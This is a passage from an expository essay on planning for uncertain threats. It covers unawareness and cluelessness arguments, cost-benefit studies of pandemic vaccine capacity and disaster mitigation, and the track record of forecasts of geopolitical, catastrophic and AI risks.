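A common objection to these methods is that they only hide the judgement about likelihood. Analysts still have to choose which futures to test a plan against, and a plan will pass if they leave out the futures in which it fails. Since no plan would survive every conceivable future, they have to exclude some as implausible, which is a judgement about how likely those futures are.

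Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds has the same problem. An analyst who recommends a plan because it succeeds in 80 per cent of the runs is treating every run as equally likely, so the result depends on how the possibilities were divided up. The unlisted threat is one of the four states in the tables above, but splitting it into ten kinds of surprise would make it ten of thirteen.

Analysts can avoid part of this difficulty by reporting the conditions for failure instead of counting failures. Readers can then apply their own probabilities to the stored results. The objection is correct that someone still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. But it is easier to agree that a chance is above 2.25 per cent than that it is 3 per cent, and everyone can see where the judgement is made.

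### Threats nobody has thought of

A simulation can test only the futures that someone put into it. Planners can allow for the rest by reserving some probability for "something else", as in the worked example. Reserving nothing is hard to defend, because a planner who gives A, B and no event a combined probability of 100 per cent should be willing to bet everything they own that nothing else will happen.

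A planner who identifies a specific threat previously covered only by "something else" must revise the other probabilities. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed keeping the old probabilities in the same proportions to one another. Suppose a planner gives threat A 2 per cent, threat B 1 per cent and no event 97 per cent, then learns of threat C and gives it 3 per cent. The old figures fall to 1.94, 0.97 and 94.09 per cent, so A is still twice as likely as B.

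The rule extends the familiar principle that people should not change beliefs that the news does not affect. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. It could go wrong if, for example, A is a national power failure, B is a flood, and the planner hears for the first time of solar storms, which can bring down power grids. The planner should then think A more likely relative to B than before.

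Deciding how much to reserve for surprises is harder. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) describe the puzzle in *Beyond Uncertainty*. People have no control over which possibilities they are unaware of, and each discovery surprises them, yet they seem to learn in which situations surprises are common. A planner could reasonably reserve more for surprises from a five-year-old technology than from a river with two centuries of flood records.

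The planner must also put a value on an outcome they cannot describe. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a similar problem about personal decisions such as having a child, where people cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like for them. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, treat these as choices in which people expect to become aware of new possibilities, and argue that the principles of rational choice can be extended to cover them.

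Planners can use past surprises to estimate roughly how often unlisted threats arrive and how much damage they do. It is harder to estimate how much a particular preparation would help, because that depends on what the next threat is. Planners can partly overcome this difficulty by describing the threat's effects instead of its cause. Many disasters injure people, interrupt supplies and create a sudden need for money, so a reserve fund will probably help with the next one. Nobody can be as confident that a laboratory that works on one family of viruses will help.

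### The cluelessness objection

Any preparation also has side effects that continue long after the threat has passed, and the planner can foresee very few of them. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves people who judge actions by their consequences without guidance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his reasoning that many important actions, and a great many trivial ones, affect which people will exist, and that the consequences of those people's lives spread indefinitely, in ways nobody can trace. On this reasoning, the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total.

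Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. Both people continue their journeys slightly later and so delay others by a few seconds. That delay can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so some of the children conceived that day will be different children. Everything they and their descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

Such effects reach more people with each generation, so we can't assume they die away. The good and bad effects also won't neatly cancel. If 10,000 independent effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, the average imbalance is about 80 times the size of a single effect, and it grows with the square root of the number of effects.

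Greaves argues that effects of this kind still don't matter to the decision. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, by an equally plausible chain of events, so the two possibilities contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities wherever the evidence favours neither side. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without restriction. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-colour cover could give red a chance of one half, because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller chance, because red is one colour among many. Analysts who count futures face the same problem. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be sound, since medical statistics depend on one, and that it clearly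 applies to the matching stories about the old lady.

Greaves thinks a different kind of case is a real problem, one where the arguments on each side differ too much for us to assume they cancel out. For example, charities that give out bed nets save children from malaria, which also affects the size of the population. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and these effects could outweigh the lives saved. A pandemic laboratory raises similar doubts because it trains people who might spot an outbreak early but also spreads skills that someone could misuse.

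Greaves tentatively describes a person in this position as holding several probability assignments, under which different actions are best. A permissive rule excludes an action only if some alternative is better under every assignment, so the planner may build the laboratory or not. A restrictive rule allows an action only if it is at least as good as every alternative under every assignment, and there may be no such action.

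Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues against Greaves that the distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the cluelessness objection to general scepticism about knowledge, which few people take as a reason to stop believing in an external world. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, replies that whether something matters is a separate question from whether anyone can keep track of it.

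The most useful reply for planners is Burch-Brown's argument, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), that people who cannot trace the consequences of one action may still have good statistical reasons to believe that a pattern of action tends to turn out well. This supports measures with a long record, such as clean water or disease monitoring. But those records cover only decades or perhaps centuries, so they cannot show that the pattern holds over thousands of years.

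### Influence that fades with time

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks how much the far future should count if people's ability to predictably influence it fades. Longtermism, which Beckstead defends, is the view that the very long-run future matters most. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health work in poor countries, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years.

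Tarsney deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of lasting that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so on that assumption it raises the chance by about 2 in 100 trillion.

The benefit lasts only until some later event makes the original success irrelevant. For example, humanity might survive the next thousand years but die out soon afterwards, or it might die out and another intelligent species might take its place. If such events occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

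Suppose humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually. The extra chance of survival is then worth 0.00012 healthy years annually, or about 0.00012/r in total, where r is the annual rate of such events. To match public health, r must be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. If humanity settles other stars, the value at stake grows over time, and the threshold rises to 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years, which is much easier to meet.

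Less pessimistic inputs raise the threshold. If the $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the future solar system held 100 times as much value each year as Earth does now, the threshold without space settlement would be 0.006, or about one event every 170 years. Uncertainty also favours longtermism. Even with the original tiny effect on survival, reducing extinction risk is worth at least 47 times as much as the public health work if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million.

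Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives this challenge if people are willing to maximise expected value, but is uneasy because, on some plausible views of the world, most of the expected value comes from combinations of assumptions with a joint probability of perhaps 1 in a billion billion. There is no agreed way to modify expected value so that such small chances don't determine the choice.

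The model addresses only part of the cluelessness objection. It accounts for how long a benefit lasts but assumes that the money makes survival more likely. Tarsney notes that the money could make survival less likely. If a planner cannot tell which effect it will have, a long future magnifies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

### Unawareness as a reason to suspend judgement

DiGiovanni (2025) takes the objection further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, pointing out that people cannot conceive of many of the futures that bear on their choices. DiGiovanni therefore replaces the single number of ordinary expected value with a range that allows for unimagined outcomes. For an impartial altruist, who cares about everyone affected, however distant, the ranges are too wide to rank one strategy above another. Intuition doesn't settle the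 ranking either, because people have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good plan into a bad one. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument on the EA Forum, concludes that consequences never justify an impartial altruist in preferring one action to another.

One reply is that a person who has no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall should count them as zero. *Cluelessness* rejects this because not knowing the direction of the effects is not evidence that they cancel out exactly, and because learning of one new consequence should change one's view of those still unknown. A commenter answers that anyone who learns something about the direction should adjust their estimate, and will then have a better one. This answer works only if the person can turn what they learn into a single number, which DiGiovanni doubts.

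*Unawareness as a computational constraint* holds that people fail to consider some possibilities because they have not had time to think them all through. It treats what remains as ordinary uncertainty, which may be large but can still be described with precise probabilities. This account fits a planner who overlooks a combination of known hazards better than one who lacks the concept of the threat, as someone in 1850 lacked the concept of a computer virus. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that unknown possibilities may overturn any conclusion, but recommends starting from the reasons for and against particular actions instead of trying to assess the welfare of the whole world.

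How much of this a planner has to worry about depends on which consequences they are responsible for. A health ministry responsible for its own citizens over the next thirty years can ignore most of the distant effects, and it has records to guide it on the rest. A foundation that judges its grants by their effect on the next million years has to consider the distant effects too. But even if DiGiovanni is right, the foundation has no reason to think keeping its money would turn out better, because doing nothing also has unforeseen consequences.

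## Cost-benefit studies of preparedness

The example of threats A and B used invented numbers, but economists and engineers have estimated real costs and benefits for a few kinds of preparation, mainly vaccine factories and protection against floods, storms and earthquakes. Most of these studies use models to calculate the losses a chosen hazard should cause with and without the preparation, then compare the difference with the cost of preparing. Observational studies, which check whether places that spent more beforehand later lost less, are rarer. They cover whatever threats actually arrived, so their results don't depend on a modeller's decision about which threats are possible.

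### Vaccine factories built before a pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) models the return on building spare vaccine capacity before the next pandemic. It starts from a catalogue by Marani and colleagues of 476 epidemics since 1600, 271 of which have records of deaths and duration. Marani and colleagues measured each epidemic by its deaths per thousand people per year and fitted a fat-tailed curve to the results, meaning that extreme epidemics are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. The mix of small and large epidemics has stayed fairly stable since 1600, so the whole record can be used to estimate the curve's shape. The estimate of how often epidemics arrive now uses only the latest 20 years of data, which reflect modern medicine. Together, these give a chance of about 1 per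 cent a year, or once in 105 years, of an epidemic at least as deadly as Covid-19.

Glennerster and colleagues then put a monetary value on deaths, using a global average of $1.3 million per life. They based their estimate of lost output on just five epidemics (the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid-19), in which ten times as many deaths went with about three times the economic loss. They added the cost of disrupted schooling, assuming the same ratio to lost output as in Covid-19. The total averages $712 billion a year, of which deaths make up 73 per cent. They capped severity at the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, and removing the cap more than doubles the annual loss, to about $1.5 trillion.

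The programme they assessed would spend $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards. Together with any capacity the world could add once a pandemic began, this would be enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of humanity within six months. It would pay for capacity to make 24 billion courses a year, about three per person, because many production lines would be set up for vaccines that turn out not to work. In the model, even when a type of vaccine succeeds, only 30 per cent of its capacity is ready to produce a successful version. Another 40 per cent can switch after two to six months, and the rest is useless in that pandemic.

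Compared with waiting for a pandemic and then building factories as fast as possible, the programme finishes vaccination about seven months sooner. In the next pandemic at least half as deadly as Covid-19, it averts an extra $539 billion of losses for an extra cost of $35 billion, a net gain of $504 billion. These are present values, which count money for less the later it comes. The gain is large because the expected loss from that pandemic is $8.4 trillion, of which the programme averts only about 6 per cent.

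### If the next pathogen resists vaccines

The gain of $504 billion allows for a 20 per cent chance that no vaccine works, in which case the programme saves nobody and wastes the extra $35 billion. In the other 80 per cent of cases it averts about $674 billion in losses on average. Since the average benefit rises in proportion to the chance of success, the programme would break even if that chance were only about 5 per cent.

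The model also assumes that vaccines can prevent only half of the harm, because treatments and other measures may deal with some of it and some people will refuse a vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues found that waiting would be the better choice only if this share fell to 3 per cent or pandemics became 20 times rarer. However, they changed one assumption at a time. Halving the frequency of pandemics cuts the gain to $293 billion, and lowering the share of preventable harm to 30 per cent cuts it to $288 billion. Making both changes would reduce the gain to roughly $160 billion.

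The 80 per cent chance of a working vaccine comes from earlier work on Covid-19, and the next pathogen may be a harder target. Researchers worked on HIV for decades without producing a vaccine. The historical losses also include bacterial epidemics such as plague, while the factories are mainly for use against viruses. Glennerster and colleagues recommend developing new antibiotics as a separate precaution. A record that begins in 1600 is little guide to pathogens engineered to evade vaccines. The break-even point is low enough that the factories could be worth building even if such estimates are far off, but the study gives no reason to expect any benefit from them in a war or a power failure.

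The estimates changed considerably between versions, even though the programme's price stayed the same. The first column below comes from the original working paper, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022).

| Estimate | October 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from pandemics per year | over $800 billion | $712 billion |
| Years between events as deadly as Covid-19 | 138 | 105 |
| Cap on annual deaths per thousand people | 5.7 | 17.8 |
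| Value of a life | $1.08 million | $1.3 million |
| Net gain from the programme | over $400 billion | $504 billion |

The expected losses fell while the gain from preventing some of them rose. The same researchers changed their answer by about a quarter in less than a year, so the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, though they still found the programme worthwhile. Other researchers' forecasts differ by more. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a later World Bank chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites a forecast that events at least as severe as Covid-19 will come at least once every 50 years. Doubling the frequency of pandemics in the 2023 model raises the gain to $749 billion. The chapter also cites an estimate that influenza alone costs about $500 billion a year, surprisingly close to the 2023 total for all pathogens. The choice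 of method seems to matter about as much as which diseases are included.

### What American disaster spending achieved

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, an observational study, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on disaster preparedness in American counties with the damage those counties later suffered, using data from the presidential election cycles from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes from one election to the next. They also controlled for earlier damage, because a county that has just had a terrible storm tends to receive more money and to suffer less next time, whatever it does with the money.

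Healy and Malhotra found that a 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles came to $670 million, so an extra $6.7 million of spending averted about $49 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar. They estimated total savings of about $15 per dollar spent, assuming that the projects would keep working but lose 6 per cent of their value each year, and discounting later savings at 4 per cent.

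The $15 estimate is uncertain. The standard error of the 0.105 estimate implies a range of about $3 to $27, before allowing for doubts about how long the projects last. Counties did not receive the money at random, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result. Healy and Malhotra also point out that the $15 is an average. If governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next project will return less than that.

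Unlike the vaccine model, the study did not have to assume which disaster would come. If a county prepared for a flood and then had an earthquake, the data include both the spending and the damage, and the wasted money lowers the average. The estimate therefore accounts for some misidentification, but only among ordinary American hazards over less than two decades.

Healy and Malhotra found that spending meant to improve the response to disasters, such as training for emergency crews, had no detectable effect on damage. The benefit came from other spending, a category that includes flood control and protection against beach erosion. The study counted only damage to property and crops, so it does not rule out other benefits of general preparation, such as rescuing people from flooded houses.

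Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness funding can also fall suddenly. Rumbach found in *Hazard Mitigation Is Back, Baby* that approvals of federal grants to reduce disaster damage fell from about $200 million a month in January 2025 to almost nothing by midyear, and began to recover only in 2026.

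### Returns by hazard

The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American body chartered by Congress, has produced the best-known modelled estimates. Its researchers estimated the future losses that stronger buildings and other protective measures would avert. *Mitigation Saves* (2020) gives these savings per dollar spent:

| Hazard | Building to recent codes | Upgrading private buildings | Federal grants |
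|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | $6 | $6 | $7 |
| Hurricane wind | $10 | $6 | $5 |
| Earthquake | $12 | $13 | $3 |
| Wildfire | – | $2 to $8 | $3 |
| All hazards studied | $11 | $4 | $6 |

The return depends on the project and its location as well as the hazard. Earthquake upgrades to private buildings return $13 per dollar spent because the researchers chose a few cheap fixes for especially weak structures, while federal earthquake grants return $3. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) broke down the grants by state and reported savings of nearly $7 per dollar in Kansas and just over $3 in California.

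The result can depend on what researchers count as a benefit. Federal wind grants cost $13.6 billion and should save $70 billion, but $62 billion of that is the value of avoiding deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. Without it, the grants would return about 60 cents on the dollar. Healy and Malhotra left out deaths and injuries, so their $15 is not directly comparable with the institute's $6. The wind results also show the value of everyday use. Storm shelters that double as school gyms or cafeterias return $8 per dollar, compared with $4.25 for safe rooms in homes, because a school that needs a gym anyway pays only for the strengthening.

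The institute's original study put the return on grants from FEMA at $4, according to PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk news site. The later figure of $6 also covers grants from two more agencies, and the methods changed. EESI's *It's Payback Time*, an article from an American environmental policy group, notes that a 2018 update assumed buildings would last 75 years instead of 50, which gives each measure more time to pay for itself. Independent experts reviewed the work, but some of the funders had an interest in the outcome. The institute's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) acknowledges that the International Code Council, which writes model building codes, helped pay for the part of the study on adopting codes.

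The $6 average also comes from projects that had already passed a cost-effectiveness test. FEMA's main mitigation programmes can fund only cost-effective projects, according to a 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A government that relaxed the test to spend more should expect a lower return.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Resilience Report 2025* estimates that every dollar not invested in resilience can cost communities up to $33 in lost future economic activity. This figure is newer and higher than the institute's averages, but it shouldn't replace them because it is the top of a range and comes from a business lobby's scenarios.

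### When one catastrophe changes the case for averting another

All these studies assess one kind of programme at a time. In a 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck showed why this can mislead when catastrophes are large. Suppose there are three catastrophes, and people would permanently give up at most 20 per cent of their consumption to avert any one of them. If averting each costs 18 per cent, each programme is worthwhile when assessed alone, but people would not give up three times 20 per cent, or 60 per cent, to avert all three.

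Martin and Pindyck's method starts with w, the largest share of consumption people would give up to avert a catastrophe. It converts w into a benefit that can be added to the benefits of averting other catastrophes. Under a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the benefit is 1/(1 − w) − 1. If w is 20 per cent, the benefit is 0.25. Averting two such catastrophes has a benefit of 0.5, for which people would give up at most 33.3 per cent of consumption. Each project to avert a catastrophe costs 18 per cent of the consumption that remains after paying for the others.

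| Catastrophes averted | Most people would give up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Two | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| Three | 42.9% | 44.9% |

The best choice is to avert just one of the three catastrophes. Averting a second loses most of the gain, and averting all three leaves people worse off than averting none. Each payment makes people poorer today, so the next one hurts more. Averting a catastrophe also makes people in the future richer on average, which weakens the case for further sacrifices for them.

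The vaccine programme's first $60 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of world output, so paying for it would hardly affect what people could afford to do about other threats. But large projects can raise the standard that small ones must meet. Once people in the example have averted one catastrophe, a small project is worthwhile only if its benefit, assessed by itself, is more than 1.25 times its cost. The vaccine programme would easily meet this standard, because it averts losses of about 15 times its extra cost.

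### Catastrophes that have never happened

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It argues that the US government should spend much more on preventing them, even if it counts only the lives of Americans alive today. American agencies already value lives by how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, so the loss from extinction is very large but finite. This avoids the difficulty with unlimited losses in Beckstead's view.

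Their calculation has four steps:

1. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant.
2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion alive, an American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
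3. They estimate that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.
4. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. This gives $1.27 trillion, which falls to $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent.

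The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The least supported figure is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and say that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This example explains what the estimate means but gives little reason to believe it. On their cautious figures, the measures must reduce the risk by about 0.062 percentage points to break even. If Ord's estimates are right, they would have to remove about 3 per cent of the decade's risk, which seems achievable. If the true risk is a tenth as large, they would have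 to remove a third of it.

No catastrophe on this scale has ever happened, so nobody can check Ord's estimates against a record. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative, and note that in one survey machine-learning researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in wording. They also accept that this decade may be safer than later ones. To defend the estimates, they cite other published ones that they think roughly agree, and argue that the many close calls with nuclear weapons make it reckless to put the risk of nuclear war this century below 1 per cent. But forecasters often read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

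The budget also matches the probabilities poorly. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI, though AI accounts for more than half of the total risk they count. To produce the whole 0.1-percentage-point reduction, the pandemic measures would have to remove about a third of the pandemic risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade. Ord's estimate excludes pandemics that kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects, so the share they would need to remove is lower, but a single total for all three threats hides the mismatch between spending and risk.

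Shulman and Thornley's stronger argument for the pandemic spending doesn't depend on unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If such pandemics occur about once a century, cutting their annual probability from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. They think a cut of that size is easily achievable. This is still a judgement, but the figures for the pandemics' frequency and cost are based on experience.

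### When the model fixes the threat in advance

A study that assumes a particular threat can help a planner decide how much to build. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, the first $30 billion of initial spending gains $303 billion. The next $30 billion gains another $201 billion, and gaining that amount again takes a further $53 billion. These figures let a planner compare programmes of different sizes, provided that the next pandemic is of the kind the model describes.

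A planner who doubts that the next threat will fit a study's model can calculate how much misidentification would still leave the programme worth its cost. Let q be the chance that a serious threat, if one comes, fits the model, and let t be the fraction of the programme's benefit that would carry over to threats that don't. If the other threats would cause similar losses, the expected benefit is q + (1 − q)t times the study's estimate. The vaccine programme breaks even when this multiplier is about 6.5 per cent, so it would be worthwhile even if q were only 10 per cent and the factories were useless against other threats. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their measures need a multiplier of at least 62 per cent. If t were 30 per cent, q would have to be about 46 per cent.

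A high benefit-cost ratio therefore gives some protection against the effects of naming the wrong threat, but the studies that report such ratios cannot be used to estimate q or t.

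## How well future threats have been forecast

Forecasting records give some evidence about q, the chance that a serious threat, if one comes, is the kind a planner prepared for. Forecasting studies can show how well people judge the threats they have thought of, and how fast accuracy falls as they look further ahead. But researchers write the questions, so every event they score is one that somebody had already thought of, and the studies cannot show how often the threat that arrives is one that nobody had considered.

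### Experts' forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from specialists and published the main results in 2005. Most were answers to multiple-choice questions about the next one to five years, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Specialists did little better than people from other fields, and often failed to beat a simple rule that projected past rates of change. The Long Now Foundation says the study found that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues deny that the study showed this.

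Accuracy also fell less over longer forecasting periods than people often assume. Figures from the 2005 study, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reproduced, imply that specialists' forecasts explained about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13 per cent over longer periods, usually three to five years.

Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

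Tetlock and colleagues graded the forecasts mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
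|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score a forecaster would get by using the actual frequency of such changes as the probability for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand. Nuclear specialists easily beat that score at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that did not. Specialists on borders did no better than the other forecasters.

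These results allow a rough estimate of q. A planner who prepared for every change that the nuclear specialists rated above 50 per cent likely would have been ready for 74 per cent of the changes that occurred, compared with 41 per cent for a planner who relied on the other forecasters. On borders, the figures are 37 and 34 per cent respectively. These figures are calculated from the counts in the study and leave out forecasts of exactly 50 per cent. About a quarter of the specialists' warnings on each topic were false alarms, although some false alarms may be warnings that led a government to prevent the event.

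Most threats are probably harder to forecast than these, because the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance. The list of possible nuclear powers included all three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers during the period (India, Pakistan and North Korea), but building a bomb takes years of work that outsiders can often detect. The samples were also small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the specialists spent about a minute on each country.

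The forecasters also tended to underestimate how much risk builds up over time. A threat with a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each five-year period has a 41 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years. Forecasters who gave a threat a chance of 10 per cent or more over five years usually raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. A planner who makes the same mistake will undervalue preparations that last for decades.

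Forecasters who tend to dismiss rare disasters can still score well. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5 per cent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, against 13 per cent for the others. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. The Brier score does little to discourage such low estimates. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for one who gave it 10 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks, which would make the penalties 4.6 and 2.3.

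Tetlock later helped create the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The project identified unusually accurate forecasters, now known as superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* links accuracy to intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability, teamwork and time spent updating forecasts. About 375 days before a question closed, superforecasters were still much better than chance, while ordinary forecasters were not. But most of the project's forecasts were for events only one to six months ahead.

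### Why old predictions teach so little

Researchers can score decades-old predictions instead of waiting decades for new results. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this for Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found it hard to learn much of value.

Many old predictions are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. That could mean one universal vaccine, which does not exist, or routine vaccination against several diseases, which does. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check if nobody kept the relevant statistics.

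Few forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has a good record if they claimed 50 per cent confidence, but a poor one if they claimed 90. It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were, and anyone can build up a good record by predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Most studies also cannot show why some forecasters did better than others, or whether the results apply to the kinds of forecast a foundation makes.

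Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts. One problem was that the researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described which antennas deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations had had those antennas since 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

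Tarsney cites a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that found long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by its model of a random guess. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. A foundation that judges its grants by their effects over thousands of years therefore has no known record to show whether anyone can forecast that far ahead.

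### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts answered the same questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some forecasts could be checked within a few years, and others only at the end of the century. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

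Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after months of discussion. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives their median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3 per cent for experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. A measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth about 170 times as much under the concerned group's estimate as under the sceptics'.

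By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's review of them, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
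| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on progress in similar AI systems, so the errors in forecasting them are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and the median expert expected 60 times as much. Planners therefore can't correct for the mistake about AI by assuming that every technology will arrive earlier than forecast.

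Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the result was still no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

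The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but that gives a funder little reason to trust their higher estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risk. A person can also be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe. The next set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

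### When human-level AI will arrive

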